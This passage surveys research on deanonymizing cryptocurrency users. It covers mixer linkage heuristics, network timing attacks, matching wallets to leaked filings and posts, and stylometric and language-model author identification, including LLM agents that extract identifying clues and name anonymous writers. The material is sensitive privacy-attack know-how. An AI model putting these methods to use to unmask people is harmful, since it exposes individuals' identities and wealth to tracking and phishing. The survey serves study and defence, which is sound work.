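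Each Tornado Cash pool accepts one fixed amount, such as 1 ETH (Ethereum's own currency). A depositor's software creates a secret and sends the pool 1 ETH along with a scrambled version of the secret, which the pool adds to a public list. Later the depositor submits a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that they know one of the secrets behind the list without revealing which one. The pool then pays 1 ETH to any address they choose. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) explains that the equal amounts prevent anyone from telling deposits apart by value. If 400 people have deposited and none has withdrawn, the next withdrawal could belong to any of them, which is about 8.6 bits of uncertainty.

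A new address has no ETH to pay the transaction fee, and funding it from an old address would reveal the owner. Tornado Cash therefore lets people use a relayer, a third party who submits the withdrawal and keeps part of it as payment.

Researchers haven't needed to break the mathematics, because users give themselves away. Béres and colleagues looked for three mistakes:

- Someone deposits from an address and later withdraws to the same one.
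- Someone types in an unusual fee by hand, down to the ninth decimal place, and uses it for both the deposit and the withdrawal.
- Someone sends money directly between the address that deposited and the address that withdrew, often because the "clean" address has run short.

In the mixer's first few months, up to April 2020, these mistakes linked 17.1% of the 1,272 withdrawals from the 0.1 ETH pool and 5.3% of the 132 from the 100 ETH pool. Most of the linked users had waited less than a day to withdraw. For a withdrawal from the 0.1 ETH pool, assuming that the deposit came within the previous day cut the average anonymity set from about 400 to 12. But if the user waited longer, every candidate in the smaller set is wrong.

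#### Later and larger studies

*Clustering Deposit and Withdrawal Activity in Tornado Cash* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) extended this to August 2024 and to two other blockchains. Two rules, based on reused addresses and direct payments, linked between 5.1% and 12.6% of withdrawals, depending on the blockchain. A third rule, which pairs each deposit with the next withdrawal from the pool, raised the total to 34.7% on Ethereum. Together, the three rules traced more than $2.3 billion.

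The pairing rule deserves much less trust than the others. If one person deposits at noon and a stranger who deposited a month ago withdraws at 12:05, the rule treats them as the same person. The paper calls it speculative. The abstract cites statistical tests to support the rule, but the test described compares direct payments between users with payments between random addresses, which supports a different rule. Reused addresses on Ethereum account for over $1.1 billion of the $2.3 billion, and that portion is well supported.

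Railgun, a newer private pool on Ethereum, accepts any amount and lets people pay each other inside the pool. In *A Tattered Cloak of Invisibility*, Huseynov, Shahzaib and colleagues (2026) linked each of 17.65% of its withdrawals to a single deposit. Many users had submitted their withdrawals themselves instead of using relayers. There were 6,856 such withdrawals, and 60% of the addresses that paid the fees for them had also made deposits.

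Letting users choose amounts creates a weakness that Tornado Cash doesn't have. If someone deposits 1.3 and 0.7 ETH and later withdraws 2 ETH, an investigator can search for deposits that add up to the withdrawal. Huseynov and colleagues used a laptop to search deposits from the 30 days before each withdrawal, which reduced the anonymity set by a median of 3.42 bits, or about elevenfold. But only 85 withdrawals had exactly one matching set of deposits. A match can also be a coincidence, and they had no list of true owners to check how often that happened.

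#### Learning from the mistakes

The newest learned models replace these rules but depend on them for training examples. In *Tracing Your Account*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a graph model to predict whether two Tornado Cash addresses have the same owner. The model processes the pool's history in 100 time slices, so it can use the order of events as well as the connections. On 16,805 labelled pairs, it reached 94.9% precision and 85% recall. BERT4ETH reached 51% precision on the same data, which supports the view in the survey that the field is moving towards graphs.

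Those labels came from fee patterns and from the timing of deposits and withdrawals. The model also receives timing information, so it may partly be reproducing the labelling rules. A smaller test used 140 pairs labelled from ENS records instead. The model ranked a true pair above a false one 97% of the time on the large set and 84% of the time on the smaller one.

Precision would also fall far below 94.9% in a real search. Miao and colleagues report that the model wrongly accepted 17% of the pairs that had different owners. An investigator who compared one withdrawal with 1,000 possible deposits would get about 170 false matches and might also find the true one. Better labels would help, but they are scarce. The benchmark in *Correlating Account on Ethereum Mixing Service via Domain-Invariant feature learning* (2025) had only 291 pairs. Whatever the labeling method, the labels mostly cover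 people who made privacy mistakes, so nobody knows how well these models find people who didn't.

### Monero and Zcash

Monero and Zcash build privacy into the currency. A Monero payment lists the coin the payer is spending among decoys, which are coins from other people's past transactions. A ring signature proves that the payer owns one of the listed coins without revealing which.

Early versions of Monero let people pay without decoys, which weakened other users' privacy. Suppose one payment openly spends coin X, and another lists X and Y. The second payment must have spent Y, because X was already spent, so an investigator can rule out Y in every other list. Wallets also tended to choose decoys older than the coins people really spend, so the newest coin on the list was usually the real one. Monero later made decoys compulsory, hid the amounts and changed how wallets choose decoys, and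 in 2022 it raised the number of decoys to 15. According to *ART* (2025), a study of criminal behaviour on Monero, the early techniques no longer work, and newer ones have limited effect and need strict conditions and a lot of computing power.

Zcash makes privacy optional. Payments inside its shielded pool hide the sender, the receiver and the amount, but anyone can see coins enter and leave. People who put in an unusual amount and soon took out the same amount were easy to trace. Miners also made the early pool look busier than it was, because they had to pass newly created coins through it and usually took them straight out again. These transfers did little to hide anyone else's activity. An upgrade in 2018 made private payments practical on phones, and since 2020 miners have been able to receive their rewards inside the pool. Neither change protects someone who deposits and withdraws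 the same unusual amount.

An attacker can also create a distinctive amount by sending the target a payment with unusual final digits, then watching for those digits when money leaves the pool. Researchers first described this attack for Zcash. Béres and colleagues estimated from ordinary Ethereum activity that the digits would survive about 22% of the time for people with no more than 50 transactions, and almost never for very active users.

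### What an internet connection gives away

The methods so far rely on the ledger, but a payment also travels over the internet. In the classic attack, someone runs a computer that connects to almost every other computer in a cryptocurrency's network and records which one announces a transaction first. Allen and colleagues note that this work has mostly estimated the source statistically rather than with trained models. The attack also misses most people today, because their wallets don't join the network but send transactions to a company's server, which announces them.

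*Time Tells All* describes a way around this. After sending a payment, a wallet such as MetaMask repeatedly checks with the server whether the payment has gone through, and it receives confirmation shortly after the transaction enters the ledger. The traffic is encrypted, but an internet provider can still see the size and timing of each message. The researchers trained a random forest to recognise the confirmation from this size and timing data, and it was right 99.74% of the time.

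The eavesdropper now knows roughly when a customer's payment entered the ledger. In August 2024 Ethereum averaged about 153 transactions per block, so the three most recent blocks would contain around 460 candidates. When the same customer pays again, the eavesdropper makes a second list and keeps only the addresses that appear on both. A few very active addresses appear on nearly every list. The researchers calculated that these would cause 98% of attempts to fail after three payments, but that removing the busiest 0.03% of addresses would reduce such failures to 1.5%.

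The attack was tested on 90 simulated users in Sydney, Zurich and Nanjing, who copied the payment patterns of real people. After three payments, it identified the correct address 96.8% of the time on an Ethereum test network and 95.3% of the time in a smaller trial on the real network. Very active users were safer, with an average of 17 candidates left. The attack did far better than any of the ledger-only methods, but few people are in a position to use it. The attacker has to watch the target's internet connection, and the target has to keep paying from the same address and connection. The attack reveals an internet address rather than a name, although an internet provider knows which customer is using it.

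Monero users can hide their internet addresses with Tor, a network that passes traffic through several volunteers' computers, but *Deanonymizing Monero Transactions in Tor Network* (2026) shows that an attacker can still uncover them. Monero software running over Tor first sends a new transaction to a few selected peers that are also on Tor, so a malicious peer can learn which Tor user created it. The attacker then adds a recognisable pattern, called a watermark, to the traffic and uses it to link that user to a real internet address. The paper reports tests of the method on the live Tor network and Monero's main network. Monero's decoys and hidden amounts don't prevent the attack, because it doesn't depend on identifying which coin was spent.

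### Which protections depend on the user

Some of these protections are built into the system and apply to everyone. Tornado Cash refuses any deposit that isn't a standard size, so an unusual amount can't identify a user. Monero no longer accepts payments without decoys. The early attacks on Monero stopped working because of changes like this, not because its users became more careful.

Other protections depend on the user, who has to choose a new address for each withdrawal, pay a relayer, wait, and never send money between the old address and the new one. Tornado Cash can't enforce a waiting period, because it can't link a withdrawal to its deposit. Béres and colleagues suggest that wallets add random delays and create new addresses automatically. Wallets should also fix the timing leak, which users can't see. *Time Tells All* reports disclosing the leak to 12 blockchain and wallet developers,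 seven of whom have confirmed it.

Even a careful user's anonymity depends on other users. Each time an investigator links someone's deposit to a withdrawal, that deposit drops out of the anonymity set of everyone else who used the same pool.

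## Matching wallets to leaked records and social media posts

Someone who knows a few facts about a person's spending can search a set of payment records for the one account that fits them all. Those facts have to come from outside the records, such as from a receipt, a leaked spreadsheet or a boast on Twitter. The search doesn't require clustering or a trained model.

### Four purchases on a credit card

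*Unique in the shopping mall* (de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues, 2015) measured how many facts it takes to pick out one bank customer. The study used three months of credit card records covering 1.1 million people and 10,000 shops in an unnamed country. Each record gave a customer code, a shop, a day and a price, but no name or account number.

For each customer, the researchers drew a few purchases at random and counted how many people in the data had made all of them. In their example, an acquaintance knows that Scott went to a certain bakery on 23 September and a certain restaurant on 24 September. If only one customer code is linked to both visits, it is Scott's, and the acquaintance can see everything else he bought.

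The shop and day of four purchases were enough to single out 90% of customers. Knowing the rough price as well (for example, that a $15.13 purchase cost between $5 and $16) raised the share by 22% on average, presumably with most of the gain when the searcher knew fewer than four purchases. Women and people with high incomes were slightly easier to single out than men and people with low incomes, respectively. Drawing the purchases at random probably understates the risk, because it tends to pick shops the customer visits often, while a searcher who could choose would pick unusual visits.

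Blurring the records protected most customers only when few of their purchases were known. The researchers merged neighbouring shops into groups of 350, widened each date to a 15-day window and kept only rough prices. Knowing four purchases was then enough to single out fewer than 15% of customers, but knowing ten was still enough to single out more than 80%.

### Does standing out mean being identified?

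In *A new privacy debate* (2015), a page of letters in *Science*, Daniel Barth-Jones and four colleagues objected that the study had not identified anyone by name. They said it assumed that an intruder could learn where and when a target had shopped and how much they had spent, without showing how often that is possible. They also pointed out that the study's 1.1 million people were probably only a fraction of the country's population. The one record that fits Scott's two visits would therefore belong to a stranger if Scott used a different bank.

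De Montjoye and Pentland replied that an attacker may well know which bank a person uses. They gave the example of a bank that shares its coded records with a retailer for analysis. The retailer's loyalty scheme already links names to purchases, so the retailer could find its own customers in the bank's data and see what they buy elsewhere. If a customer sometimes pays cash, the attacker just needs a few more clues.

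The retailer is a realistic attacker, but an unusually well-informed one. The 90% figure doesn't apply to a stranger who has two clues but doesn't know where Scott banks, and who is much less likely to identify him. Some evidence suggests that a larger population would not protect Scott much. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) models the risk for location data and finds that it falls only slowly as the data set grows. However, de Montjoye worked on both papers, and location data may differ from shopping data.

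Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer (2015), in *Supplementary Materials for How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization*, criticized how de Montjoye and colleagues had blurred their data. De Montjoye and colleagues had used fixed intervals for each type of information, regardless of how the values were distributed. A fixed price band may contain only one customer, and a combination of price and date may still be unique after each is blurred separately. Sánchez and colleagues recommended *k*-anonymity, which sorts similar records into groups of at least *k* and gives every record in a group the same ranges. With *k* = 3, a searcher who knows all of a person's listed characteristics has at most a one-in-three chance of choosing the right record.

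The researchers could not get the card data, so they used 3,985,166 discharge records from Californian hospitals, after filling in values that the state had masked. Someone who knew a patient's age, sex, ethnicity, race, postcode, county, hospital, season of admission and length of stay could single out almost 75% of the records. That share fell to zero once the researchers applied *k*-anonymity.

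De Montjoye and Pentland (2016), in *Response to Comment on "Unique in the shopping mall"*, answered that the hospital data was very different from modern data sets with many details per person. Their objection is reasonable because each hospital stay was a separate record with nine characteristics, while a card customer's code links months of purchases. It is easy to find three patients with similar stays, but making three people's shopping histories similar would mean blurring them until they were of little use. Sánchez and colleagues themselves wrote that the risk would rise if a code linked a patient's separate stays.

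Blockchains make privacy harder to protect. A public ledger contains every account on its blockchain, so an account that is unique in the data is unique among all accounts. The ledger also permanently records exact amounts and times, so only the outside information, such as a leaked record or social media post, can be vague.

### What each clue is worth on Ethereum

Smirnov and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Ethereum. They began with the 216,376,711 accounts active at any time up to the end of 2024, so singling out one account takes $\log_2(216{,}376{,}711) \approx 27.69$ bits of information.

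Off-chain cues fall into two classes. Transaction cues describe one event, such as the day of a payment, its amount, the token sent or the service used. Account cues describe the owner's address over time, such as its balance, its first day of activity or the tokens it has held. Either kind is more useful when the fact is rare, the person stated it exactly and the source is credible. "I sent 1.502 ETH" is more useful than "I sent some ETH", and a court filing is more credible than a tweet.

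The table gives the average information gain from several single clues. The last column converts the average into a typical number of accounts left.

| Clue | Bits | Accounts left |
|---|---|---|
| Month of a transaction | 5.79 | 3.9 million |
| A token with over 100,000 users | 8.36 | 660,000 |
| Day of a transaction | 9.82 | 240,000 |
| Hour of a transaction | 13.91 | 14,000 |
| A token with 5,000 to 10,000 users | 14.93 | 7,000 |
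| Exact quantity transferred | 24.66 | 8 |

An exact amount matched only one account 70% of the time. The average number of matches was still about eight, because so many people send round amounts such as 1 ETH.

Part of an address reveals even more. People who post screenshots often hide only the middle of their address. Smirnov and colleagues report that the first four and last four characters identified 99.8% of accounts, but they tested this on a 1% sample of addresses, where matches between addresses are rarer. Eight characters allow about 4.3 billion combinations. With 216 million addresses, roughly one in twenty should share its combination with another, so the figure for the full ledger is probably nearer 95%.

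To combine clues, the researchers used set intersection. They listed all the accounts that fit each clue and kept those that appeared on every list:

$$S = S_1 \cap S_2 \cap \dots \cap S_N, \qquad k = |S|$$

If *k* is 1, the search has found a single account. The method is fast and easy to check, but it can fail when someone uses more than one account. If someone buys a token from one account and borrows money from another, neither account fits both clues, so the search finds either nobody or a stranger who happens to have done both.

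Co-author Friedhelm Victor works for TRM Labs, which sells blockchain tracing and so benefits when people believe that tracing works. However, the ledger data is public and the researchers released their code, so anyone can repeat the counts.

### Scoring a vague post

People rarely post exact amounts and times, so Smirnov and colleagues describe a second method that scores how closely each account fits a post. They illustrate it with an invented post whose writer started buying a token called LINK a year ago, kept accumulating it, and added close to 1,000 units last week.

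The post contains four clues. Each gets a weight for how much it should count, and each account gets a similarity between 0 and 1 for how well it fits:

- **Token (weight 0.4):** 1 if the account transferred LINK in the period, otherwise 0.
- **Amount (0.25):** 1 if within 10% of 1,000, 0.5 if within 50%, otherwise 0.
- **Time (0.2):** 1 if within a day of the date a week before the post, 0.5 if within seven days, otherwise 0.
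- **Age (0.15):** 1 if the account's first activity was within three months of a year ago, 0.5 if within six months, otherwise 0.

The score of account *e* is the sum of the weights multiplied by the similarities:

$$\text{Score}(e) = \sum_i w_i \cdot \text{Sim}_i(e)$$

The researchers apply this to five made-up accounts:

| Account | LINK | Amount | Days off | Age | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
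| 1 | yes | 1,020 | 1 | 11 months | 1.000 |
| 3 | yes | 980 | 5 | 15 months | 0.900 |
| 2 | yes | 1,400 | 0 | 12 months | 0.875 |
| 4 | yes | 600 | 2 | 24 months | 0.625 |
| 5 | no | 1,000 | 0 | 12 months | 0.600 |

Account 3, for example, scores 0.4 for the token, 0.25 for the amount and 0.15 for age. It is five days off, so it gets half of the 0.2 for time, which brings its total to 0.9. Account 2 has the right day, but 1,400 units is only loosely "close to 1,000", so it loses half of the 0.25 for amount, which is more than Account 3 loses for time.

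A search for exactly 1,000 LINK on the exact day would have rejected all five. Scoring keeps near matches and ranks them. A false clue lowers the owner's score but doesn't remove the owner from the list.

The researchers chose the ranking's weights by hand, and a score of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance of being right. Account 5 has no LINK transactions, yet it ranks just behind an account that does. Some account will also rank first even if the writer's own account isn't on the ledger. That could easily happen here, because someone who buys LINK on an exchange and leaves it there makes no payment from their own address. Smirnov and colleagues present the scoring as an illustration, and all their measured results come from set intersection.

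### When weak clues add up

Some clues overlap. Knowing that an account has made at least ten transactions gives a searcher 3.41 bits of information by itself. But it adds only 0.78 bits if the searcher already knows that the account has put a program on the blockchain, because people who write such programs usually make many transactions.

Two clues can also yield slightly more information together than the sum of what each yields alone. An account's first transaction day gave 11.20 bits on average, and one widely used token gave 6.32. Together they gave 17.90 bits, 0.38 more than their sum of 17.52. The paper's text incorrectly describes this as 0.38 bits more than either clue alone, but its chart has the correct figures. Knowing both clues leaves about 890 possible accounts out of 216 million. Real owners may be slightly harder to identify, because the researchers seem to have paired days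 and tokens at random, and a real person's first day and favourite token are more likely to be a common combination.

Several facts of the same kind can be enough to identify an account. In one test, the searcher knew some of the dates in 2024 on which an account had sent a transaction. In another, the searcher knew some of the tokens an account had ever sent, counting only tokens that more than 50,000 accounts had used.

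| Facts known | Dates: average accounts left | Dates: singled out | Tokens: average accounts left | Tokens: singled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361,082 | 0% | 268,407 | 0% |
| 3 | 1,840 | 0% | 178 | 19.1% |
| 5 | 84 | 0% | 30 | 25.5% |
| 7 | 10 | 1.7% | 11 | 39.3% |
| 10 | 2.1 | 59.2% | 3.6 | 52.2% |

Five dates narrow the field from 216 million accounts to an average of 84 without identifying anyone, so a person who has revealed five may feel quite safe. Five more dates are enough to identify most people.

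The token figures are rougher. The share of accounts singled out drops from 27.5% with four tokens to 25.5% with five, although another true fact about the same account cannot add accounts to the list of matches. The tests must have used different accounts or token combinations at each step, and the samples may have been small.

Both tests also favour the searcher. An account with ten known dates must have been active on at least ten days, which rules out occasional users. The dates test also left out accounts with more than 250 transactions that year, mostly to exclude bots, so the searcher has to know that the target's account is below that limit. For the tokens test, the searcher must know that the target sent a token from the account, not just that they mentioned owning it.

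*Temporal fingerprints* (2024) suggests that timing would still help link profiles without exact dates. It matched profiles across trading platforms on Ethereum using only the distribution of time gaps between consecutive actions, without data on what users traded or with whom, and reports better results than earlier models.

### The Celsius filing

In October 2022, during its bankruptcy, the lender Celsius filed more than 14,000 pages that listed customers' names beside their recent transactions. Celsius and the committee representing its creditors had both asked to hide the names, according to The Block's *Celsius creditors face fallout from U.S. bankruptcy disclosure process* (2022). Judge Martin Glenn allowed them to hide only home and email addresses. He reasoned that a name without those details was not enough to expose a customer to identity theft or physical danger.

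The filing gave the date, token and exact amount needed to look up a payment on the ledger, though it left out blockchain addresses and the time of day.

Smirnov and colleagues simulated the filing instead of using the real one, for ethical reasons. They took 11 wallet addresses known to belong to Celsius, collected the token payments into them, and checked how often a payment's details matched only one sending account. The exact quantity alone singled out 75.0% of depositors. Adding the day and the token raised this to 85.7%. The day and token without the quantity singled out only 0.6% and left an average of 52 candidates. If Celsius had disclosed the amounts in broad ranges, most of its customers would probably have been much harder to find.

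#### What happened with the real names

The news site The Block had already tried the attack on the real filing, with the analytics company Nansen. *Celsius filing last year revealed 15,000 personal crypto wallets holding $3 billion* (The Block, 2023) reports that they matched about 127,000 of more than 568,000 deposits and withdrawals to 52,057 wallets. They looked at only four currencies, all on Ethereum, so a wider search would have matched more.

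About 30% of the matched wallets (15,759) probably belonged to people named in the filing. Nansen judged that exchanges owned another 32,683, which appeared among the matches because many customers had sent money to Celsius straight from an exchange such as Coinbase. The remaining 3,615 belonged to trading programs and similar services.

The simulation has no equivalent step and counts any sending account as a depositor, so a payment from Coinbase's wallet would count as a success even though the wallet isn't the customer's. The Block also had to look one step further back than the simulation did to get past Celsius's deposit addresses for individual customers, so some of the simulated "depositors" may have been those addresses. The 85.7% figure is good evidence that payment details are nearly unique, but it overestimates the share of customers an attacker could trace to a personal wallet.

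Among the customers the attack reached, nearly 900 personal wallets held more than $100,000, and 13 held more than $10 million. About 1,600 had an ENS name, which some owners use as a public identity. The Block also found 1,003 names that appeared in both the filing and an earlier leak from Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys. The Ledger leak included home addresses. Some of the shared names were common and may have belonged to different people. The Block did not report confirming any of the matches with the owners, so the attack's error rate is also unknown.

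Courts later became more cautious. The bankruptcy judges for the exchange FTX and the lender Genesis let the companies hide individual customers' names, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Recent Consumer/Creditor Privacy Issues in Crypto Industry Bankruptcies*. The Genesis judge cited phishing attempts against Celsius customers and called the risk real, although the article notes that nobody knows whether publishing those customers' names had made the attempts easier.

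### Clues that people never chose to reveal

Like Celsius customers, many people who pay with cryptocurrency online can be identified without disclosing anything themselves. *When the cookie meets the blockchain* (2017) found that many shops' websites passed payment details to the advertising and analytics companies that track visitors. Some passed on the Bitcoin address created for that one purchase, which identifies the payment on the ledger. Many also passed on the customer's name or email address, so the tracking company could connect the payment to a person without guesswork.

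Wallet software can also leak identifying information. *The Masks We (Think We) Wear* examined wallets that run as browser extensions and found that they reveal enough to link several addresses to one user and to connect a person's browsing with their wealth on the blockchain. The weakest assumption in the Ethereum tests is that everyone has a single account. Leaked links between addresses would help with this, because a searcher could combine a person's accounts before checking the clues. Smirnov and colleagues suggest using address clustering in a similar way, but they did not try it.

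They also recommend mixers and say that services like Tornado Cash make these attacks impossible. The studies that linked Tornado Cash withdrawals to deposits contradict that.

### What the language model did

None of the searches above needed AI. Once someone has noted details such as "LINK, about 1,000, last week", an ordinary database query can find the matching accounts. The slow part is reading people's posts to find those details, and Smirnov and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model released in 2025, to do this.

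The model received the list of clue types and some worked examples. It picked out the clues in each post, recorded their values, grouped the ones that seemed to concern the same transaction or account, and rated how believable they were. The researchers ran it on 10,000 tweets about cryptocurrency from January 2020 to April 2021. It found at least one clue in 23.8% of them, and those tweets averaged 3.63 clues each. Almost half of the clues were tokens that somebody held or had transferred. Addresses and exact balances were rare.

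The 23.8% figure is shaky. The researchers did not remove bots, spam or scams, and many posts that praise a token come from people paid to promote it. In the researchers' own check, the model correctly decided whether there was a clue in 99% of 300 artificial posts, but it agreed with human labellers on only 88.3% of 300 real tweets. It found all the marked types of clue in only 7 of 23 posts with clues. If those 23 were all the posts in which the labellers saw a clue, a program that always answered "no clue" would have agreed with them 92% of the time.

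The people also made mistakes, missing some clues that the model caught and sometimes assuming that anyone who praised a token owned it. But 23 out of 300 is under 8%, so the true share of tweets with a usable clue may be well below a quarter.

The researchers extracted clues from the tweets but did not search the ledger for them or try to name anyone, so the study did not measure how many of the tweets would lead to an account. One typical tweet probably wouldn't, because a single popular token leaves about 2.7 million candidates and the writer may not have been telling the truth. The danger comes from a person's whole posting history, which might mention ten tokens and a dozen dates over several years. A language model makes it easy to read all of it, and an agent can then search the web for the writer's name.

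The same extraction could protect writers before they post. Smirnov and colleagues propose a browser extension or wallet feature that scans a draft and warns about details such as an exact amount. It would also have to check the writer's old posts, because the tenth date a writer reveals does far more damage than the first.

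## Identifying authors by writing style and code

Stylometry identifies authors by their measurable habits of writing or coding. *LLM one-shot style transfer for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) describes computational stylometry as the study of style through quantitative patterns in text. Without using the ledger, stylometry can link an unsigned text, such as a trader's pseudonymous forum posts, to something the same person wrote under their own name, even if the posts mention no token, payment or date. If the trader has also posted an address under the pseudonym, the match connects that address to their name.

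### Turning a text into numbers

The classic clues to authorship are function words, the small grammatical words such as "the", "but" and "which". People use them at fairly steady rates whatever the topic, usually without noticing. Analysts also count punctuation marks, measure sentence length and vocabulary, and examine how a writer structures sentences.

The literary scholar John Burrows published Delta, a simple way to compare such counts, in 2002. Suppose Anna and Ben are the two suspects for an unsigned text. The table gives invented rates per 1,000 words and how much each rate typically varies between writers.

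| Word | Typical variation | Unsigned text | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| but | 1 | 7 | 6.5 | 4 |
| the | 10 | 50 | 55 | 52 |
| which | 1 | 5.5 | 5 | 3.5 |

Delta takes the gap between two texts for each word, divides it by the typical variation $s_i$, and averages the results:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|x_i - y_i|}{s_i}$$

Anna's Delta is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.5, and Ben's is (3 + 0.2 + 2) / 3 ≈ 1.7, so Anna is the better match. Dividing by the variation keeps "the" from outweighing the rarer words. A real comparison would use a hundred words or more.

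Choosing between Anna and Ben is called attribution. It always ranks one candidate first, so if Carol wrote the text but wasn't included, Anna still comes first. Verification tests only whether Anna wrote it. This requires knowing how low Delta usually is between two texts by the same person, and how often it is just as low between texts by different people. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) describes verification as a critical part of forensic linguistics, the use of language analysis in legal cases. An investigator with no suspect has to start with attribution, usually among a very large group of people.

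*On the Feasibility of Internet-Scale Author Identification* (Narayanan, Paskov et al., 2012) showed that a program could identify some anonymous authors by comparing their posts with about 100,000 blogs. The program's first guess was right slightly more than 20% of the time, and the true author was among its top 20 guesses about 35% of the time. When it was allowed to give no answer in uncertain cases, more than 80% of its answers were correct, but it identified only half as many authors, or roughly one in ten. These results come from a test in which every anonymous author had a matching blog among the candidates.

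### An agent that measures style

In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) built an agent that gives measurements of writing style to GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model. They tested it on news articles without bylines.

The agent first notes an article's topic, date and likely publisher. It then searches the web for journalists who might have written it and compares samples of their work with the article. Ordinary software counts features of the text, while the model assesses the tone and describes the style. The model then uses both sets of results to estimate how likely it is that the same person wrote the samples and the article.

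In the easier test, the researchers named a journalist and asked the agent which articles in a set that person had written. Half the articles were by other people. The table gives the agent's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, when it had 500 earlier articles by the journalist. Guessing would score about 0.5.

| What the agent compared | F1 |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary and word length | 0.73 |
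| Overall style, as the model describes it | 0.65 |
| Sentence length, punctuation, function words, parts of speech | 0.62 |
| Positive or negative tone, opinion or fact | 0.58 |
| Reading difficulty | 0.55 |
| Everything together | 0.83 |

The score fell to 0.36 with ten target journalists to tell apart. The measurements clearly helped. Without them and with only a few samples, the model did no better than guessing, because it repeatedly rated two formal news articles as very different in style.

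The agent did badly when it had no suspect. Its list of 20 possible authors included the right one for only 1.2% of 1,000 articles, and in the full test it never named the right person. When the researchers gave it a database of journalists and their past work, the list included the author 78.1% of the time, but the agent's first guess was right for only 7.8% of articles, and one of its top three guesses was right for 15.6%.

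### Naming authors from memory

In late 2026, a much simpler method did far better. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, list of candidates or other writing samples, so they had to rely on what they had learned in training.

A fair test needed texts that the models could not have seen with the authors' names attached. One of the researchers had been program co-chair of ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2020, so he had access to 15,136 peer reviews, written by 3,342 people, that the conference had never published. Claude Fable 5.2, a model that Anthropic released in November 2026, correctly identified the reviewer for 55% of the reviews. The other four models scored between 5% and 49%, and the only open-weight model scored lowest.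 On a sample of 2,000 reviews, giving Fable 5.2 the conference's public list of reviewers raised its accuracy to 76%. It could have scored at most 84%, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list.

The models' stated confidence is also a fairly good guide to whether their answers are correct. On recently published texts, Fable 5.2 gave at least 25% confidence for about a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were correct. An attacker could discard the other answers and still identify many people.

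Fable 5.2 also gave the right username for 31% of recent Reddit comments. Accuracy rose sharply with how much the user wrote, from 2% for people who had not posted in that forum over the previous year to 69% for those with more than 500 posts. Because a username is only another pseudonym, this is linkage rather than deanonymization, but it can help anyone trying to connect a target's carefully used account to a careless one.

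The researchers could predict who was at risk by asking a model to rate its familiarity with each name. Fable 5.2 identified 76% of the reviews by people it rated most familiar and none by people it rated unfamiliar. Academic reviewers publish for a living, so 55% is much too high an estimate for the average wallet owner. It may be about right for developers and commentators who write constantly about cryptocurrency.

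Some of these results aren't strictly stylometry, because the models used what the writers said as well as how they wrote. For 34 recent papers, Desai and colleagues gave another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, a few topic keywords and asked who worked on that problem. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time. This rose to 53% when the model was given the title and abstract, and to 76% when it was given the full text and asked directly who wrote it. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) likewise has models choose among five candidate authors using only a title and abstract.

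The two studies tested different people with different methods, and editors smooth out a journalist's style, so the increase from 7.8% to 55% doesn't measure ten months of progress. Comparing models on the same Reddit comments is a better guide. Opus 5.5, released less than two months before Fable 5.2, identified who wrote 17% of them, a little over half as many as Fable 5.2.

### Programmers and smart contracts

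Fable 5.2 did best on Reddit's programming forums. In one about C++, it named the account behind 79% of the comments. Programmers' habits also show in their code. Two people who solve the same problem will choose different variable names and divide and arrange their code differently.

Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues measured programmers' coding habits in *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry* (2015). They used entries to a Google programming contest, where everyone had solved the same problems, so the subject of the code could not reveal who wrote it. Their software turned each program into a syntax tree, a diagram of how its instructions nest, and they trained a random forest to recognize each person's patterns. It picked the right author out of 1,600 about 94% of the time.

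Code authorship is harder to identify on Ethereum partly because smart contracts, programs that run on the blockchain, are stored as bytecode, the stripped-down form that machines execute. Bytecode lacks the original variable names and comments, although many developers publish the original code too. Some of a programmer's style can still survive compilation. In *When Coding Style Survives Compilation* (2018), Caliskan and colleagues correctly matched ordinary compiled programs to their programmers 83% of the time among 600 candidates.

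In *Exploring Ethereum's Blockchain Anonymity Using Smart Contract Code Attribution* (2019), Linoy, Stakhanova and Matyukhina tried to match Ethereum contracts to the addresses that deployed them, using both source code and bytecode. They reported good accuracy with a small set of features, and also tried the method on contracts from known scammers and Ponzi schemes. Code attribution could link two addresses that have never paid each other, which the clustering rules for Ethereum often cannot do.

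Copied code is the main weakness in identifying smart contract developers by style. Contest entrants write their own programs, but contract developers routinely start from public templates, so two strangers' contracts may be nearly identical. An analyst would have to remove the shared code first and might have little left to study. The address that publishes a contract may also belong to the developer's client or colleague. A developer who has an AI write the contract leaves fewer traces of their own habits.

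### Disguising a text

Prose is also harder to attribute when it is likely AI-written. Desai and colleagues ran a commercial detector on 1,559 recently published peer reviews, and it flagged 770 as likely AI-written. The models identified the reviewer for only 1–4% of the flagged reviews, while Opus 5.5 identified the reviewer for 28% of the others.

Having an AI reword your own writing protects you less. The researchers used Google's Gemini 4 Argon to make each author's style harder to recognise without changing the meaning. Opus 5.5's accuracy then fell from 16.8% to 10.4% on Reddit comments, and from about 41% to 15% on a smaller set of private peer reviews. Well-known authors gained little. Of 34 stories by writers very familiar to Opus 5.5, it identified 32 before the rewriting and an average of 27.5 after.

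Zhang and Zhang propose a more targeted defence. Their agent identifies which writing habits revealed the author, and a language model rewrites the article to change them. Plain paraphrasing cut the agent's F1 score for a single target only from 0.83 to 0.76, while guided rewriting cut it to 0.56, close to guessing. When there was no suspect, the share of articles whose true author ranked in the top three fell from 15.6% to 3.5% with plain paraphrasing and to 1.2% with guided rewriting.

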